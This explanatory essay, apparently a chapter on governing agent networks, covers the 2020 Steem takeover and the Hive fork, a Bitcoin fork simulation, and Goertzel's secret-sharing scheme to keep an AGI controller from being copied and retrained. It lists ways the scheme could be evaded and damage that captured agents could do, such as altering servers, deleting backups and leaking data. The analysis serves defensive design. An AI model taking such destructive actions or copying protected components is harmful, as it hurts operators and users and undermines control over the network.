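In 2020, members of the Steem network left after it was captured and took a copy of it with them. Steem was a blockchain for a social network, and its token holders elected 20 "witnesses" to produce the blocks. Steemit, the company behind the main website, had held a large stake since the launch. Brave New Coin's *Steemit takes control as exchanges reject a hostile takeover* quotes a user who said the company had agreed to spend this stake on developing Steem and had never used it to vote for witnesses.

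In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain TRON, acquired Steemit and its stake in Steem tokens. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) puts the stake at 30% of all tokens, while news reports put it at about 20%. On 24 February, the Steem community installed software that stopped the stake from voting.

On 2 March, Steemit took over the network with the help of three exchanges. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, Huobi, Binance and Poloniex contributed more than 42 million units of Steem Power (tokens committed to voting). Most of these tokens presumably belonged to the exchanges' customers. Steemit used the votes to replace all 20 leading witnesses and install a new version of the software that restored its stake's voting rights.

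The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported on 3 March that the exchanges Huobi and Binance had denied taking bribes and had pulled their votes. Several Steemit employees resigned, including the lead blockchain developer. According to ForkLog, Sun said that he had never intended to take over the network and that all parties would withdraw their votes. He maintained that he had been protecting property from "malicious hackers", meaning the witnesses.

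By 18 March, members of the Steem community were planning to leave, as The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) reported. They scheduled the launch of their own blockchain, Hive, for 14:00 UTC on 20 March. Binance and Huobi supported Hive, according to cryptonewz's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020). The two exchanges' votes had made the takeover possible less than three weeks earlier.

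Hive started from a copy of Steem's accounts and posts but left out Steemit's stake. The members who left therefore kept their content, their balances and their choice of witnesses, but not the Steem name. Sun kept Steemit and its stake on the old chain, and *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* records that he also kept control of Steem.

None of the repair procedures would have helped here, because the new witnesses won with valid votes and nobody needed to sign conflicting ones. The two sides also disagreed about who the attacker was. The community had frozen Steemit's stake before Sun voted with it, suspecting he would, and he regarded the freeze as the attack. Signatures can't settle that disagreement, but forking let each side act on its own view.

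### What decides a contested split

After an exit, both branches may claim to be the real network. *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery* (Foytik, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) simulated such contests by running real Bitcoin software on small model networks. The full version had eight groups of miners, 24 economic nodes (such as exchanges and payment firms) and 28 ordinary users. Each of the 1,330 valid runs began with the network split between old and new rules. Miners and businesses could then change sides as prices and profits shifted.

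Economic weight, which depended mostly on how much bitcoin a participant held for itself or others, mattered more than a majority of the computing power. The outcome was in doubt mainly when the side with the new rules started with at least 45–50% of the economic weight but no more than 78–82%. Individual users had no detectable influence. More support from miners did not always help the new rules. In one range of settings, committing the largest mining group to the new rules made them lose when they would otherwise have won.

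The simulation's design favours some of these findings. Foytik and colleagues assigned 96.5% of the economic weight to the economic nodes, about two thirds of it to four exchanges, so it isn't surprising that ordinary users had no effect. Their price formula also gave economic support a weight of 50%, compared with 20% for computing power. The thresholds apply to Bitcoin under these assumptions, and the operator of an agent network can't use them to determine what share of support an exit would need.

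To survive, a branch needs honest voters, but it also needs the people and businesses that rely on the network to accept the branch's decisions. This is consistent with what happened at Steem, where the same exchanges backed first the takeover and then the exit.

### Making a network hard to copy

Hive's founders could leave with a working network because they could copy Steem's software and record. Hostile members can also copy a network. Ben Goertzel, who works on decentralised AI at the SingularityNET project, wants a global network of machines to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he worries that somebody could copy part of this system and retrain the copy to replace its beneficial goals with harmful ones.

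Goertzel proposes designing the network so that no part an attacker could take would contain its most dangerous abilities. In his system, an inference controller chooses the next step of reasoning, using patterns that the network has learned across many subjects. The network would divide this controller into secret shares, which are useless until enough of them are combined. The machines would then use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets them calculate the next step jointly without assembling the whole controller in one place. Because this is slow, the network would use it only to choose certain high-value steps and would run most of the reasoning normally.

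The number of machines that must cooperate would depend on the task. A routine question might need no such protection, but one that combined biology, chemistry and security might need a set number of reputable machines from each field, independent validators and approval from the network's governing body.

Goertzel acknowledges the scheme's limits. An attacker could train an imitation of the controller by watching its outputs for a long time, create enough false identities to supply the required machines, or find a single debugging log that reveals the controller. A young network would have little protection, because it would not yet have learned much that is available only from the whole network. An authorised group could also use the intact system for harm. The mathematics is at an early stage, and Goertzel reports no test of the scheme against an attacker.

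The proposal also conflicts with the case for exit, and a simplified version shows how. Suppose each of N agents holds one share of the controller, any t shares are enough to run it, and a of the agents are hostile. The honest agents can leave with a working controller only if

t ≤ N − a

and the hostile ones can't do the same only if

t > a

A threshold can let the honest agents leave with the controller and stop the attackers from doing so only if fewer than half the agents are hostile. With 40 hostile agents out of 100, any threshold from 41 to 60 does both. With 60 hostile agents, no threshold does. At a threshold of 50, only the attackers can take the controller. At 67, neither group can run it alone, so the honest agents have to give it up or keep working with the attackers. At 35, either group can leave with it.

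The choice therefore depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do. If it would only be a nuisance, as with a social network's posts, it makes sense to keep the system easy to copy so that honest members can always escape a hostile majority. If it could cause a catastrophe, a high threshold is safer, but honest members then lose that escape and depend on the network's identity checks and governance never failing.

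### What a fork cannot undo

Repair and exit both change the network's record, but neither reverses what has already happened outside it. Sridhar and colleagues describe an attacker who splits a currency's record, pays the same money to two exchanges and withdraws the proceeds from both before either notices. The community can later cancel either payment, but one exchange will still have lost its money.

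In the access-rights network, returning to number 40 cancels the grant, but it does not reverse changes the deployment account made to the production servers while half the network considered it authorised. It also cannot restore a backup that an agent deleted or retrieve customer data that the account sent elsewhere. An attacker that has copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can keep running that model after the network has expelled every agent the attacker controlled.

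The operator needs a log of the actions that agents on both branches took outside the network during the split, since the losing branch may have changed real servers too. Someone then has to reverse each action where possible, replace every password and key that the captured agents could read, and tell the people whose data has leaked.
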